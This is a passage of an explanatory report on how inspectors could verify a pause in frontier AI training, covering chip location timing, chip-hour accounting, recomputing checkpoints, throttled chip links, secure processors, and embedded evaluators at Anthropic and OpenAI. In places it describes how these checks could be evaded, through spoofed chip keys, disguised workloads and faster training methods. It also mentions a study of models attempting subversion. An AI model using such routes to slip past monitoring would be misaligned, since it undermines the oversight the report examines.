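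A chip could also help prove its location. Servers in known places would send it a message and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds must come from no more than 200 kilometres away. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key. If someone extracted the key, another machine could answer in the chip's place, so this method probably needs chips with better protection against tampering.

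Inspectors need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. The company would keep a register of jobs for inspectors to check, and would try to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run. This is very demanding. Over a six-week halt, 100,000 chips provide 100.8 million chip-hours. If inspectors could account for 90% of them, about 10 million would remain. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, that is enough for 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly 15 times the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty. To rule out a run above that limit, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.3% of the chip-hours.

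*How to Catch a GPU*, a July 2026 survey of verification methods, concentrates on specialised AI chips and leaves consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors for later research. It assesses only technical feasibility and does not address legal, commercial or sovereignty objections. A company might object to inspectors even if every method worked, because a register of its computing jobs would reveal a great deal about its research to a competitor.

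### Recomputing the records

Inspectors also need to know that the register is honest. One way is to repeat some of the work in it:

1. During training, the company saves checkpoints and records the data and settings it used between them.
2. It gives inspectors fingerprints of these files at the time, so that it can't rewrite them later.
3. The inspectors choose some intervals at random.
4. They load the checkpoint from the start of each interval, repeat the training and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

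If the company had falsified 5% of the intervals, inspectors who repeated 60 chosen at random would find at least one false record about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). For Heron's 60-day run, with hourly checkpoints, they would repeat 60 of the 1,440 hours, which would take 25 days on a cluster a tenth of the size. They would also have to allow for rounding differences, which can make the repeated result differ slightly from an accurate record.

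The checkpoints and data are among the company's most valuable secrets, so the inspectors would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak them. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order".

Recomputing a run shows that the company did the work it declared. To confirm a delay, inspectors would have to check all the declared work that filled the processors in the meantime, which might be thousands of small jobs. They would also have to make sure the company had no other chips.

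### Telling training apart from other work

Inspectors would have less to recompute if they could recognise training from the outside. According to Scher and Thiergart, power use alone probably isn't enough, because a cheat could disguise one kind of work as another. Recognising training might become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the company's code to learn how each kind of job normally looks.

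Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Inspectors might allow fast links within a group of 128 chips but only a slow link to the outside. Groups that train a model together have to exchange their corrections to its weights. For a model with one trillion weights, at two bytes for each correction, each exchange means sending 2 TB, which takes 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second. If a run had 100,000 steps with an exchange after each, the exchanges alone would take about 50 years. The same link would still be fast enough to carry text answers to customers.

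Better training methods could get around this limit. If the groups needed to exchange corrections only once every 500 steps, the exchanges would take 37 days, and the inspectors would have to slow the links much further. A group of 128 chips could also run small training jobs, including RL, without using the outside link.

Another approach is to put a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory to compare with the declared job, and its casing could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) noted that existing chips already had much of the necessary functionality, but that nobody had yet proved such monitoring at scale. It also warned that careless use could harm the chips' owners.

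Scher and Thiergart's estimates, from November 2024, suggest how soon inspectors could use each method:

| Method | What it could help to show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | The declared chips are still there | Immediately, with access to the sites |
| Slowing the links between groups of chips | The groups aren't sharing a large training run | Probably minor changes to existing technology, plus access |
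| Secure processors added to existing chips | The chips are doing the declared work | Under two years to design and test one version, then installation |
| Repeating declared work | The company's records are true | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |

They conclude that, with enough political will, countries could probably verify many agreements even if verification had to start very soon. Most of the methods they examined still needed years of research, but inspectors with more physical access can often do without the missing technology.

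These methods mainly apply to large training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains MIRI's draft treaty, argues that it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. It also predicts that monitoring will get harder the longer governments wait. A pause in pre-training therefore suits a treaty better than a ban on internal use, even if internal use is the greater danger.

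### The evaluators promised in September

Outsiders who work inside the company can check some of what chip counts miss. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. By the end of November, Anthropic had largely kept this promise with one organisation, and OpenAI had started a narrower arrangement.

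On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

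Anthropic's other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of attempted subversion that covers training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's alignment tests. Neither project is designed to check whether OpenAI has stopped a training run, though Apollo's staff might notice if a model supposedly withdrawn from internal use was still running.

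Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, its staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule would discourage employees from reporting that a pause was fake. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such programmes, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

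Although thezvi thinks the programme falls short of Altman's pledge, he accepts that it plausibly satisfies the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the limits of its work. Without that right, readers couldn't tell whether an evaluator had looked for a problem and found nothing or had been unable to look.

### Whether METR could confirm the delay

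An evaluator with access to Anthropic's job records could look for a large pre-training run, check the dates on new checkpoints and ask the engineers what they were working on. METR has already done something similar to investigate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data that included training compute.

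According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported that three unreleased models had finished training in July, August–September and September–October. This gave the public approximate dates for training runs it would otherwise have known nothing about.

The study ended on 29 October, before the original November start date, so it can't show that the run didn't begin. The six METR employees with continuing access are in a better position to find out. They could publish one sentence stating whether any pre-training run above a certain size had begun by a given date. METR doesn't appear to have published one by the start of December.

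Anthropic might resist, because it regards information about computing and training as commercially sensitive. It redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details could show other developers how to go faster. That is a good reason to keep a training method secret, but a weak one for withholding a start date, since Anthropic has already announced the month.

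Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, which gives an evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with them. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the study, though it received free use of the company's models. It has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

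### Auditors and staff

An auditor usually compares a company's records with a written rule, whereas an embedded evaluator can follow up anything that looks odd. To audit Anthropic's delay, someone would need a training schedule from before the decision and the job records from November onwards. Companies could cheaply preserve evidence of the originally planned date by depositing their schedules with an auditor every three months.

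Checking the 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research requires a different record, a log of which jobs use the model. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei's essay doesn't mention anyone keeping such a log or checking the wait. With a log, an auditor could find a research job that ran on day three, but would still have to trust the company's description of the job or examine the work itself.

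Employees know about activity that auditors never see. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and note that these methods can test a wide range of claims. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, without a manager present.

California's SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of that law, but only if their job involves managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on the pre-training team might not qualify. Ending a voluntary delay early wouldn't in itself breach SB 53, although a company that lied about it might break the law's ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

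Now that Anthropic is a listed company, an engineer could tell the SEC that a false statement by the company may have defrauded investors. The SEC can pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, and the law forbids the company to punish them for reporting. A secret pre-training run would need many engineers, any of whom might report it, but one researcher might be able to break the 14-day wait in an afternoon without any colleague knowing.
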